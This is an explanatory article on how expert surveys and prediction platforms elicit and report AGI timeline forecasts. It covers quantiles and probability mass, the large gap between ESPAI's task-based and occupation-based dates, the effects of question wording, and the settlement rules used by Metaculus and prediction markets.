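# Asking when AGI will arrive: question wording, probability mass and the consistency of quantile answers

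## What a timeline distribution is and how people are asked for one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, though it has no single agreed definition. For half a century, researchers have polled computer scientists, and more recently forecasters, about when it will arrive. The more careful pollsters ask how likely AGI is to arrive by each of several dates, instead of asking only for a year. They then turn each person's answers into a timeline distribution, which assigns a probability to every date AGI might arrive.

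Three current efforts collect forecasts of this kind. The research project AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which goes to researchers who publish at top AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has repeatedly surveyed the same experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that this design may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. Metaculus, an online platform, pools its users' forecasts into a "community prediction" and scores them once the outcome is known.

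### One forecast as a table and as a curve

Suppose a forecaster, Ana, thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50.

| Years from now | Chance that AGI has arrived by then | Chance that it arrives in this period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% (years 0 to 5) |
| 20 | 50% | 40% (years 5 to 20) |
| 50 | 90% | 40% (years 20 to 50) |
| Later, or never | | 10% |

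The middle column gives cumulative probabilities, which are the chances that the event has happened by given dates. The same answers are quantiles when read from probability to date. Ana's 10% quantile is 5 years and her 90% quantile is 50 years. Her 50% quantile, 20 years, is her median, and she thinks AGI is as likely to come before it as after it. Probability mass is the amount of probability on a stretch of time or on an outcome. Subtracting Ana's 10% by year 5 from her 50% by year 20 leaves 40% for the fifteen years between. The earliest dates form the lower tail of the distribution and the latest form the upper tail. Ana's last 10% covers both arrival after year 50 and no arrival at all, and her three answers don't show how it is split between them.

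The forecast can be drawn as a line on a graph, with years along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side. Ana's line starts at zero, because she thinks AGI is not here yet, and rises through her three points. It can level off but never fall, since an event that has happened by year 20 has also happened by year 30. The slope is the probability per year, which is about 2 percentage points until year 5, 2.7 between years 5 and 20, and 1.3 over the next thirty years.

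Three points do not determine the whole curve. At year 10, the probability could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Joining the points with straight lines gives 23%, and a smooth formula would give another figure. Filling the gaps is still useful, because a forecast for a single deadline can look worse than it was. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks an event very likely by 7 July and scores poorly when it happens on 14 July, though most people would call that a near miss. A curve gives a probability for every date, so it shows that the forecast was close.

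### What a single year leaves out

Ben, a second forecaster, gives AGI a 30% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 70% within 50. He suspects it will either come quickly or prove very hard. Ana has the same median, so a reporter who asked each of them for a single year would get the same answer. But Ben puts three times as much probability as Ana on the next five years, and three times as much on the period after year 50. Over the first five years, Ana's figure is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of about 2%, and Ben's to about 7%. Anyone making a five-year plan needs the probability for those years, which can't be worked out from the median alone.

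The median is also not a prediction that AGI will arrive in that particular year, since Ana gives any single year around year 20 only about a 2% chance. An average date would be no better, because it can't be calculated if any of her last 10% means "never".

Some people publish several points of their distribution rather than a single year. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A quarter of the probability falls in the seven years before the median and another quarter in the eleven years after it. The final quarter has no end date, which the writer attributes partly to the possibility of being wrong about everything and partly to a wish to leave room for sceptics. The median alone would not show the substantial chances the writer gives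 to arrival by 2027 and to a wait beyond 2045.

### Doubt, disagreement and head counts

With more than one respondent, a percentage or a range can describe different things. One person's distribution measures that person's uncertainty, the spread of many people's medians measures how much they disagree, and the share of people choosing an answer measures how common that answer is.

Two imaginary panels of ten people show how the same average probability can reflect either doubt or disagreement. On the doubtful panel, every member gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. On the divided panel, four members are certain that AGI will arrive within ten years and six are certain that it will not. The average is 40% on both, even though everyone on the doubtful panel agrees and nobody on the divided panel has any doubt. If the members had to choose between "within ten years" and "later",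 nobody on the doubtful panel would choose the earlier option, because each member thinks the later one more likely, but 40% of the divided panel would.

News coverage often reports how many respondents chose each answer. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them answered that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Together these groups make up 66% of the respondents, but this doesn't imply a 66% chance of AGI within five years, since a researcher who ticked "three to five years" may have thought that answer only slightly more likely than the next.

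ESPAI's main figure is an average of probabilities. The 2023 round gave a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A VentureBeat headline described this as a 50% chance of AI beating humans at all tasks in 20 years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average probability reaches one half. This does not mean that half the respondents expected HLMI by then, or that a typical respondent's own median was 2047. Sarma and colleagues call 2047 the survey's median, which is right for the averaged curve, but a group's "median forecast" can also mean the median of the individual answers.

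Published charts often add a shaded band around the group curve. The band usually shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not the range of opinion. Grace and colleagues warn against confusing the two in their own chart, where the band is thinner for 2023 than for 2022. The respondents' forecasts had not converged, but the 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents, which on its own would cut the sampling error roughly in half.

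### From the question to the published curve

Going from a question to a published curve involves seven choices. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey of authors at two machine-learning conferences illustrates most of them.

1. The event. Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. Wording matters a great deal here: in ESPAI's 2023 round, the 50% date for automating every occupation fell about 70 years after the one for every task.
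2. The settlement rule, which lays down what evidence will count as the event having happened. A survey can do without one as long as nobody scores the answers. Metaculus cannot, and Sarma and colleagues think that the need for a checkable rule narrows the target and probably pulls the platform's dates earlier.
3. The answer format. Some respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, while others gave the number of years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. ESPAI also uses both formats, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each respondent gets one of them, at random, for the whole survey.
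4. The end options: whether a respondent can answer that the event has already happened, or that it never will. Three pairs of dates and probabilities offer no obvious place for either.
5. The checks. From 524 responses Zhang and colleagues removed 214 without answers to the forecasting questions, 2 with unintelligible text and 12 in which the probabilities did not rise with time. That left 296.
6. The fitting. For each person they picked, from a standard family of curves (the gamma distribution), the one that ran closest to the three points. Every gamma curve reaches 100% in the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for anyone who thinks the event may never happen.
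7. The combining. They merged the individual curves into a group curve that crossed 50% in 2060. Another way of merging them gave nearly the same year but a flatter curve, and so different odds for the near future.

### Surveys since 1972

The earliest known poll had almost none of this. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. Michie (1973) printed their answers as a small graph in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*, and commented that such predictions had no objective basis and that one could only record samples of opinion. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the scientists divided roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The *Michie Survey* also notes that Michie's article says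 little about method and leaves it unclear who ran the poll.

This survey counted how many scientists chose each timeframe, so the published graph doesn't show whether someone who chose 50 years would have given AGI, say, a 5% or a 40% chance of arriving within 20 years. The 20-year period ended in 1992 and the 50-year period in 2022. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) observed that the group was not especially optimistic, despite early AI predictions' reputation for overoptimism, and knew of no other survey about human-level AI from the following three decades.

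Surveys then became more frequent. Grace and colleagues list expert surveys from 2009, 2011, 2012–13 and every year from 2016 to 2019. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys going back to 1972, with varying definitions. Every combined forecast in those surveys fell after 2030, and most fell between 2035 and 2050. Forecasts made from 2016 onward were later, mostly between 2040 and 2070.

Survey methods also changed. In both answer formats, the first ESPAI, in 2016, already collected three pairs of dates and probabilities from each person. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed the 2016 respondents again and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. To their knowledge, nobody had done this for AI forecasts before. LEAP has since been designed entirely around repeated questioning.

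Surveys on this scale can take a long time to publish. For the most recent ESPAI round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. The combined 50% date for HLMI was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 round, but the answers were already 21 months old when they were published.

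### Gaps in the method

The review by Sarma and colleagues, which the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, covers surveys, forecasting platforms, and models based on computing power and past trends. Their main criticism is that nobody can check the forecasts. They treat AGI as a one-time event that has not yet occurred, so no forecaster has a track record on it, and a good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over. AI researchers know the subject but have no special training in forecasting, while skilled forecasters lack the researchers' knowledge of AI. Sarma and colleagues find no evidence on how to weight the two groups' forecasts.

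The reviewers propose forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of who was right. In an earlier experiment, which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and practised forecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks such as MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving. The actual scores fell far into the upper tails of their distributions. Their central guesses were too low and they had put too little probability on fast progress, and a tournament would reveal both errors. The reviewers consider it an open problem how to convert a good short-term record into extra weight on a forecast for 2045.

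They also call for standard question formats and settlement rules, because a change of wording can move a median by decades and each platform defines AGI differently. The recommendation is a single bullet point with no template. Standard wording would not end the disagreement over timelines. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

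The review contains an example of the confusion it describes. Its chapter on forecasting methods compares ESPAI's results for HLMI and for full automation of labor, but defines HLMI as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. ESPAI asked respondents about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much higher standard.

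## Wording the event: tasks, occupations and shares of work

Since 2016, ESPAI has asked about human-level AI in two questions, one about tasks and one about occupations. In every round, the 50% date for occupations has been more than half a century later than the one for tasks, even though the questions look like rewordings of each other.

### Two definitions and four rounds of answers

The task question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires unaided machines that can "accomplish every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. The occupation question is about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" to the same standard. In the wording that Grace and colleagues give, respondents to both questions should ignore anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on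 a jury, and should "think feasibility, not adoption".

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents either the HLMI question or the FAOL question, so nobody answers both. In 2023, the HLMI question received 1,714 answers and the FAOL question 774. Because assignment is random, the two groups should hold similar views on average, so a large difference in their answers has to come from the questions.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 didn't work. After a pilot in which it offered half the people money, it offered everyone $50, and 15% of those it reached replied. The next round, in December 2024, went to people who had published at the same venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, or 10% of those invited, and AI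 Impacts then removed 472 whom it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. That could bias both dates, but it can't explain the difference between them.

| Survey held | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years | Wait for FAOL as a multiple of the wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
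| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts has almost halved since 2022, but they are not converging relative to the length of the wait. In 2016 FAOL was 2.7 times as far away as HLMI, and by the end of 2024 it was about four times as far. Between 2022 and 2023 the FAOL date moved 48 years and the HLMI date moved 13. That difference mostly reflects the longer wait for FAOL, since both waits shrank by a little over a third that year.

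The later FAOL dates are also less reliable. About half the respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years ahead, so their probabilities for 2116, which was 93 years away, came from the fitted curve. The gap between HLMI and FAOL does not depend on this extrapolation alone, because it also appears in the early dates. In 2023 the 10% date was 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

### When one event implies another

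These dates contradict each other if they break a simple rule. If event A cannot have happened unless event B has happened too, then A cannot be more probable than B by any date. For example, someone who gives a 30% chance to people walking on Mars by 2050 must give at least a 30% chance to people reaching Mars by then. So each quantile of A must fall on the same date as the matching quantile of B, or later.

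Now let A be HLMI and B be FAOL. If machines can do every task, and an occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, then machines can do every occupation. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 therefore requires at least a 50% chance of FAOL by 2047, but the survey's 50% date for FAOL was 69 years later. The 10% dates also violate the rule. Averaging the answers can't explain these violations, because if each person's probabilities obey the rule, the averages do too.

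Much of the wording suggests that the definitions meet the rule's premise. The FAOL definition refers to an occupation as "the task", and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, meant "task" to be broad enough to cover a whole job. FAOL also requires only that the machines *could* be built, whereas HLMI requires machines that can already do the work. If anything, that should make FAOL come earlier.

Neither definition specifies what counts as a task. A respondent may picture something short with clear instructions, such as marking an exam paper, and expect machines to do everything of that sort long before they can run a school. A head teacher also has to notice problems and decide which ones matter, and this respondent might not call that a task at all. For such a person, HLMI doesn't imply FAOL, and the two dates can differ without contradiction.

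The other weak point is that the HLMI question asks people to suppose that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question does not. The HLMI answers are therefore conditional probabilities. The chance of HLMI if science goes smoothly can be higher than the overall chance of FAOL, even if HLMI implies FAOL. Strictly speaking, then, the published dates do not prove incoherence, but it remains a question whether either weak point could account for a gap this large.

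### Could expected disruption explain the gap?

The published dates put a rough limit on how much the missing assumption can explain. In the 2023 forecasts, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives 30% by 2037, but the forecast for FAOL by that year was 10%. If the two events are otherwise the same, the chance of FAOL by 2037 must be at least 30% multiplied by the chance that science goes undisrupted. The chance of undisrupted science can therefore be at most one in three.

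Respondents would thus have had to expect, with a probability of about two in three, a major setback to science within fourteen years that was severe enough to hold up AI, which the Covid pandemic was not. They would also have had to take this into account when answering a question that didn't mention it. A straight line only approximates the real curve, but no reasonable curve through those two points would bring the probability down to a believable level. The assumption may add some years to the gap, though probably not many.

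### What respondents answered first

People in the FAOL group first estimated when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Next they had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, and estimate when that would happen. After that, they estimated when FAOL would arrive.

This lead-in could matter a lot, because the date for "all occupations" is the date for the last one to be automated. A respondent might think that machines could do nearly every job in 25 years but could not replace midwives for 90. If asked directly about "every task", she may think of work in general and answer 25 years. But if she has just named midwives and written down 90, she can hardly give a lower number for all occupations.

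The answers about single jobs show that this explanation is incomplete. Respondents gave later 50% dates for surgeon and AI researcher than for any of the 39 specific tasks in the survey. One of those tasks, solving a famous mathematical problem that carries a Millennium Prize, was itself dated later than HLMI. The 50% date for machines doing every task, HLMI, therefore came before the date for the single job of AI researcher. The prompt about the last job to go can't have caused that result, because respondents saw it after the four named jobs. Something about jobs in general, or about picturing a particular job, was already leading respondents to give later dates.

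The question about AI researchers was also about the respondents' own occupation. People may see more of the difficulty in work they know well, and may find it uncomfortable to predict when they will be replaced. AI Impacts notes that respondents skipped this question more than any of the survey's other ordinary questions, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

A trial could measure the effect of the lead-in by giving some people the FAOL question on its own and asking others to name the hardest task before they estimate when HLMI will arrive. ESPAI has kept its questions almost identical from round to round, which helps to measure trends but does not separate the effect of the wording from that of the lead-in.

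### Physical work, adoption and the word "labor"

In the preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues offered two further guesses, based on test sessions in which people talked through their answers. Respondents might include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. Or they might read FAOL as requiring employers to replace people, despite the instruction to think about feasibility.

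The idea about physical work has some support in the survey's design. Of the 39 specific tasks, only four clearly need a body: folding laundry, wiring a house, assembling LEGO and running a five-kilometre race. Each respondent saw four tasks at random, so nearly two in three would have seen none of the physical ones. Someone whose examples were all songs, code and card games could easily take "every task" to mean every task done at a desk. But three of the four occupations involve physical work, and this idea explains the whole gap only if respondents believe that robots will need another half-century or more after machines have mastered every kind of mental work, including robotics research.

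The adoption reading is plausible because "full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens to an economy, while "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of a machine. If this is the explanation, respondents foresee many decades in which machines could do any job better and more cheaply but people still hold some of the jobs. That view is possible, but it would be surprising if most AI researchers shared it, and the published answers don't show how many had it in mind.

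### Do the respondents have settled views?

Many respondents may have no firm forecast and instead work one out on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The 2016 answers look consistent with this. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers for FAOL as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. These round numbers double at each step, as one would expect from rough guesses. The HLMI answers also depend heavily on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities, which should make no difference to someone with a settled view.

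In 2023, 282 people were asked to suppose that HLMI exists and estimate how likely machines were to become vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. These answers also suggest that people who have just accepted that machines can do every *task* still expect them to take a long time to master every *profession*. HLMI only has to be better and cheaper than people by some margin, and the question asked about a vast one, so the blogger thezvi went a little too far in *AI Impacts Survey* by arguing that the 10% made no sense. Thezvi's reason was that a machine that does everything better than a person, and works in a completely different way, will be far ahead from the first day.

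Unsettled views explain why the wording matters so much, but not why it always shifts answers in the same direction, since random guesses would sometimes have put FAOL first. The most likely explanation is a combination of causes: respondents without a firm forecast hear "task" as something small and "occupation" as something large, and the FAOL group then has to think about the hardest case just before answering. This explanation is a judgement rather than a finding. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey team still considers it unclear.

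### All of the work, or 90% of it

Many surveys avoid the word "all", which makes a forecast depend on the job that is hardest to automate. A respondent who can think of one exception may push the date back by decades. A threshold such as 90% lets respondents set aside the most unusual cases.

A February 2026 survey put the threshold into wording otherwise close to FAOL's. It went to attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. The survey defined AGI as one or more AI systems that can "fully automate the vast majority (>90%) of roles in the 2025 economy". As in ESPAI, a job counted as automatable if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, and respondents were to consider feasibility, not adoption.

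The median 50% date was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. The median of the 48 answers to an optional question about the 25% date was 2030. Both medians are taken from individual answers, whereas ESPAI's dates come from an averaged curve.

The 65-year gap between the summit's 2033 and ESPAI's 2098 doesn't show how much dropping the last tenth of jobs changes the forecast, because the data can't separate the effects of wording, selection and time. The summit drew people who had already decided that advanced AI deserves urgent attention, and people who think AGI is a century away are less likely to build a career on it. Summit respondents also answered fourteen months later than ESPAI respondents.

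Earlier surveys of similar people allow a fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey used a target with a 90% threshold and the median worker as its benchmark. This is easier to meet than HLMI, which covers every task and adds a condition on cost, so by the rule for nested events it should have come earlier. Yet its 50% date was 2060, almost the same as ESPAI's dates for HLMI in 2016 and 2022, when ESPAI also recruited from two machine-learning conferences. A shift in opinion between the surveys may have hidden a real effect. Still, on this evidence, changing "every task" to "90% of tasks" made little difference, while changing "task" to "occupation" moved the date by most of a century. Many people seem to have read "every task" as "more or less every task".

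The definition used at the summit also fixes which jobs count, by referring to the 2025 economy. Without a date, the set of jobs would change over time. If AI takes over most of today's jobs and people move into new ones, a forecaster could say in 2040 that machines still can't do 90% of the work people are doing. The definition leaves open how to count roles. Truck driver may count as one role among thousands of job titles, or once for each of the millions of people who do it.

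### A share of the jobs and a share of each job

The percentage of jobs AI can automate is very different from the percentage of work it can do within each job. Suppose AI can do three-quarters of the tasks in every occupation and the rest still need a person. AI can then do 75% of tasks but cannot fully automate any occupation.

The difference between automating tasks and automating whole occupations persists even when AI can do nearly every task. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks and AI can do 95% of all tasks, scattered at random across jobs. The chance that it can do all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. So machines that can do 95% of tasks may be able to fully take over only about a third of jobs. This helps explain why people who expect rapid progress on tasks may still give late dates for occupations. It doesn't reconcile forecasts for HLMI with those for FAOL, because HLMI requires 100%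 of tasks, and at 100% the difference disappears.

Some surveys drop the threshold and ask for the share itself. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports on two polls from August 2026, one of staff at the AI company Anthropic and one of US adults. Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, and US workers expected 28%. This question is easier to answer because people know their own work better than they know the economy. But the two groups described different jobs, and work at an AI company involves a lot of programming, so part of the difference may come from the work rather than their views of AI. Converting either figure into a date for AGI would also require assumptions about how the remaining work is distributed.

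### Other choices in the wording

Because the harder version of an event can never come before the easier one, the rule for nested events also shows whether many other wording choices should move the date earlier or later.

| What the wording fixes | Harder version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | Every task | More than 90% of tasks |
| Kind of work | All jobs, manual ones included | Intellectual work only |
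| Stage | Employers have adopted the machines | The machines could be built |
| Cost | Better and cheaper than people | Better at any price |
| Human standard | The best experts | The median worker |
| Access | On sale to the public | Running inside a laboratory |
| Reliability | Succeeds almost every time | Succeeds most of the time |

How far each choice moves the date is a question for evidence, and there isn't much of it.

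Several people at the February 2026 summit said that manual jobs had pushed their dates back. One would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, and expected robots to be the limiting factor. Another pointed out that more than 10% of roles need something like a human body, including construction workers, barbers and restaurant servers, so a 90% threshold still requires robots. If 30% of roles are physical, software that does all the others reaches only 70%, and robots must do two-thirds of the physical roles to reach 90%. One to three years is small compared with the gap between HLMI and FAOL, though the person who gave that estimate expects fast progress generally.

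**Feasibility and adoption.** ESPAI counts each of its 39 specific tasks as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year, should it choose to. A task can therefore count as feasible up to a year before any machine performs it, which matters much more for a forecast two years away than for a forecast of 2060. Adoption adds a further delay that depends on laws, investment and what customers want. One respondent at the summit remarked that many of the arguments for slower timelines are really about how long AI would take to spread through the economy. Someone persuaded by those arguments could sincerely give an early date for feasibility and a late one for adoption.

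The October 2026 Cybernews survey is a rare case in which the same respondents were asked about both AGI and superintelligence. Playtech reports that the survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. It defined superintelligence as a system far better than the best experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Of the researchers surveyed, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, but only 5.9% said the same of superintelligence. The share was almost three-quarters lower under the higher standard, and differences in respondents or date can't explain the gap because the same people answered both questions in the same survey.

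ESPAI's definitions compare machines with "human workers" without saying which ones, which also makes the cost limit vague. Wages for the same job vary many times over between countries, so a machine that costs less than a truck driver in Norway may cost far more than one in India. Cybernews's definition had no cost condition, so a system that matched a trained person at a hundred times the price would have qualified.

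Neither HLMI nor FAOL requires that anyone outside the developer be able to use the system. A forecaster who assumes that the event means a public release will therefore give a later date, to allow for the time the developer spends testing the system or holding it back. The release date is more relevant to readers interested in jobs, while the date the developer first has the system is more relevant to those worried about what the developer might do with it.

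Hardly any definition of AGI specifies how often the machine must succeed, but forecasting questions about narrower events often do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when members of LEAP and other groups expected AI to succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The median year for a 50% chance of this was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, and 2037 among the public. The groups differed by up to nine years even though the kind of work, task length and success rate were the same for everyone. Precise wording removes one source of disagreement, but people can still disagree about the pace of progress.

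### Which date gets quoted

ESPAI never asks about "AGI" by name, so anyone who wants a date for AGI has to choose between its two questions, and most choose HLMI. At least five academic papers from 2024, in fields that include philosophy and economics, cite only the survey's HLMI date, as the VentureBeat headline did. This choice is reasonable because HLMI sounds more like the usual descriptions of AGI. But if respondents were thinking of small, well-defined tasks, a machine that met their idea of HLMI might be unable to do an AI researcher's job, and few people would call such a machine AGI. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to both questions instead, which for 2023 gives a 50% date of 2073.

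Grace and colleagues put both dates in their abstract, but a reader who sees both can still misinterpret them. In November 2026, two months after the newer round's results came out, Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* led with 2047 from the 2023 survey and gave 2116 further down. It explained the difference by saying that machines may be able to outperform people at any task without all jobs disappearing at once. This is a sensible point about adoption, but both questions had told respondents to ignore adoption.

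## Deciding when the question is settled

A settlement rule specifies what evidence counts, who decides that AGI has arrived, and which date to record. Users of a platform such as Metaculus are therefore forecasting the date recorded under the rule, which can be earlier or later than when the capability first exists.

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) discusses a forecast with no rule for deciding whether it came true. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published the *State of AI Report 2026*, which ends a list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. Benaich marks the report's predictions every year. He judged that two of the previous ten came true, five partly came true and three failed. He required predictions with several conditions to meet all of them, but the AGI prediction states no conditions.

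A rule usually adds some delay. Suppose the official arrival date always falls 18 months after the first AGI. Take Ana, the forecaster who gave AGI a 10% chance within 5 years and 90% within 50. For the official date to fall within five years, AGI must arrive within three and a half, which has a 7% chance if we draw a straight line through her answers. The delay therefore removes almost a third of her five-year probability, but it lowers her 50-year figure only from 90% to 88%.

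### Listed tests

Metaculus opened its best-known AGI question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, in January 2020. The original text required a "single unified software system" that can pass four tests, all easy for a typical college-educated person. In February 2026 the AI commentator Ethan Mollick counted three of the four as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

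| Test | What the system must do | Model that Mollick credited |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass for human in a conversation of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret | GPT-3 |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of human students from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 |
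| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn this Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, using less than 100 hours of play | None |

This was Mollick's own count, and Metaculus kept the question open. The results in the table come from three different models, whereas the rule requires a single system. That is probably a technicality, since later models are better at all three tests. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is a bigger problem, because developers rarely disclose enough about that data for an outsider to check it. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model has met the condition.

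The Turing test condition is also open to dispute, partly because the Loebner contest no longer runs, so someone has to decide which other tests are of the same type. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this condition the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can, for instance, ask a commercial chatbot for something its developer forbids and recognise the machine by its refusal.

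The remaining requirement is the game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Anthropic's Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play in June 2026, but that doesn't count because the rule names a different game. The skills also differ, since players can take their time deciding in *Pokémon* but must time their jumps well in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The word "unified" is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress in the Atari game. But a developer could train one large model on each of the four tests in turn, and the result might satisfy the rule without being any more general than before. A far more capable system could also leave the question open for years because nobody tests it on the old Atari game.

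A developer can settle the question by demonstrating the system or by making a "confident credible statement" that it could pass. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities. A vote in 2028 could therefore produce an official date in 2026, so a forecaster may sensibly put some probability on dates that have already passed.

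The title has changed since 2020. The question now asks about the first "weakly general" AI system, and Metaculus uses the short title "Date of Artificial General Intelligence" for a separate, harder question. Anyone comparing an old Metaculus "AGI" date with a new one should check that both come from the same question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on a play-money prediction market, uses the same four conditions:

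- The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges do their best to unmask it.
- It must be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions.
- On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject.
- It must solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

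Leading models have averaged over 90% on MMLU since about 2024. But enough mistakes in one subject's answer key could keep a model below the minimum required in every subject, and so prevent the whole question from resolving. Developers have moved on to harder programming tests and seldom report scores on APPS, the test used in the programming condition. The model car is the only condition in either question that requires a physical body, and it probably explains much of the difference between the two questions' forecast dates.

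The next table shows Metaculus's community forecasts for both questions, from pages it published in October 2025, in about June 2026 and later in 2026. Each range covers the middle half of the probability.

| Forecast made | Weakly general: median | Weakly general: range | General: median | General: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Oct 2027 | not shown | Jun 2033 | Oct 2028 to Jun 2045 |
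| About June 2026 | Jun 2028 | Nov 2026 to Mar 2032 | Feb 2033 | Mar 2029 to Jun 2041 |
| Second half of 2026 | Sep 2027 | Sep 2026 to Nov 2029 | Nov 2030 | Mar 2028 to Oct 2036 |

In the eight months from October 2025 to June 2026, the weakly general median moved eight months later, so the event stayed two years away. Forecasters may have seen no progress, or they may have been waiting for somebody to run the remaining tests, and we can't tell which from the median alone. Later in 2026 both medians moved earlier, and the gap between them shrank from almost six years in October 2025 to a little over three.

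A question can list the tests that would settle it and still go unresolved. Metaculus annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?*, for which the community had estimated August 2032. Forecasters receive no score on an annulled question.

### A company's announcement

Some prediction markets settle the question by whether a company says it has AGI, rather than by a test. Traders buy contracts that pay out if the company says so by a deadline, so a contract that pays a dollar and costs 44 cents suggests a probability of about 44%. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The rule doesn't define AGI. It requires only that OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI, and OpenAI is also the source used to verify the outcome.

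Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* extends the rule to every company, public or private, and requires the company to state outright that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. A small start-up looking for publicity could settle this market by making such a statement. In June 2026 the prices implied a 64% chance before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. By the rule for nested events, these should be at least as high as the OpenAI prices. For 2030 they were 27 points higher, though the two readings were taken two months apart.

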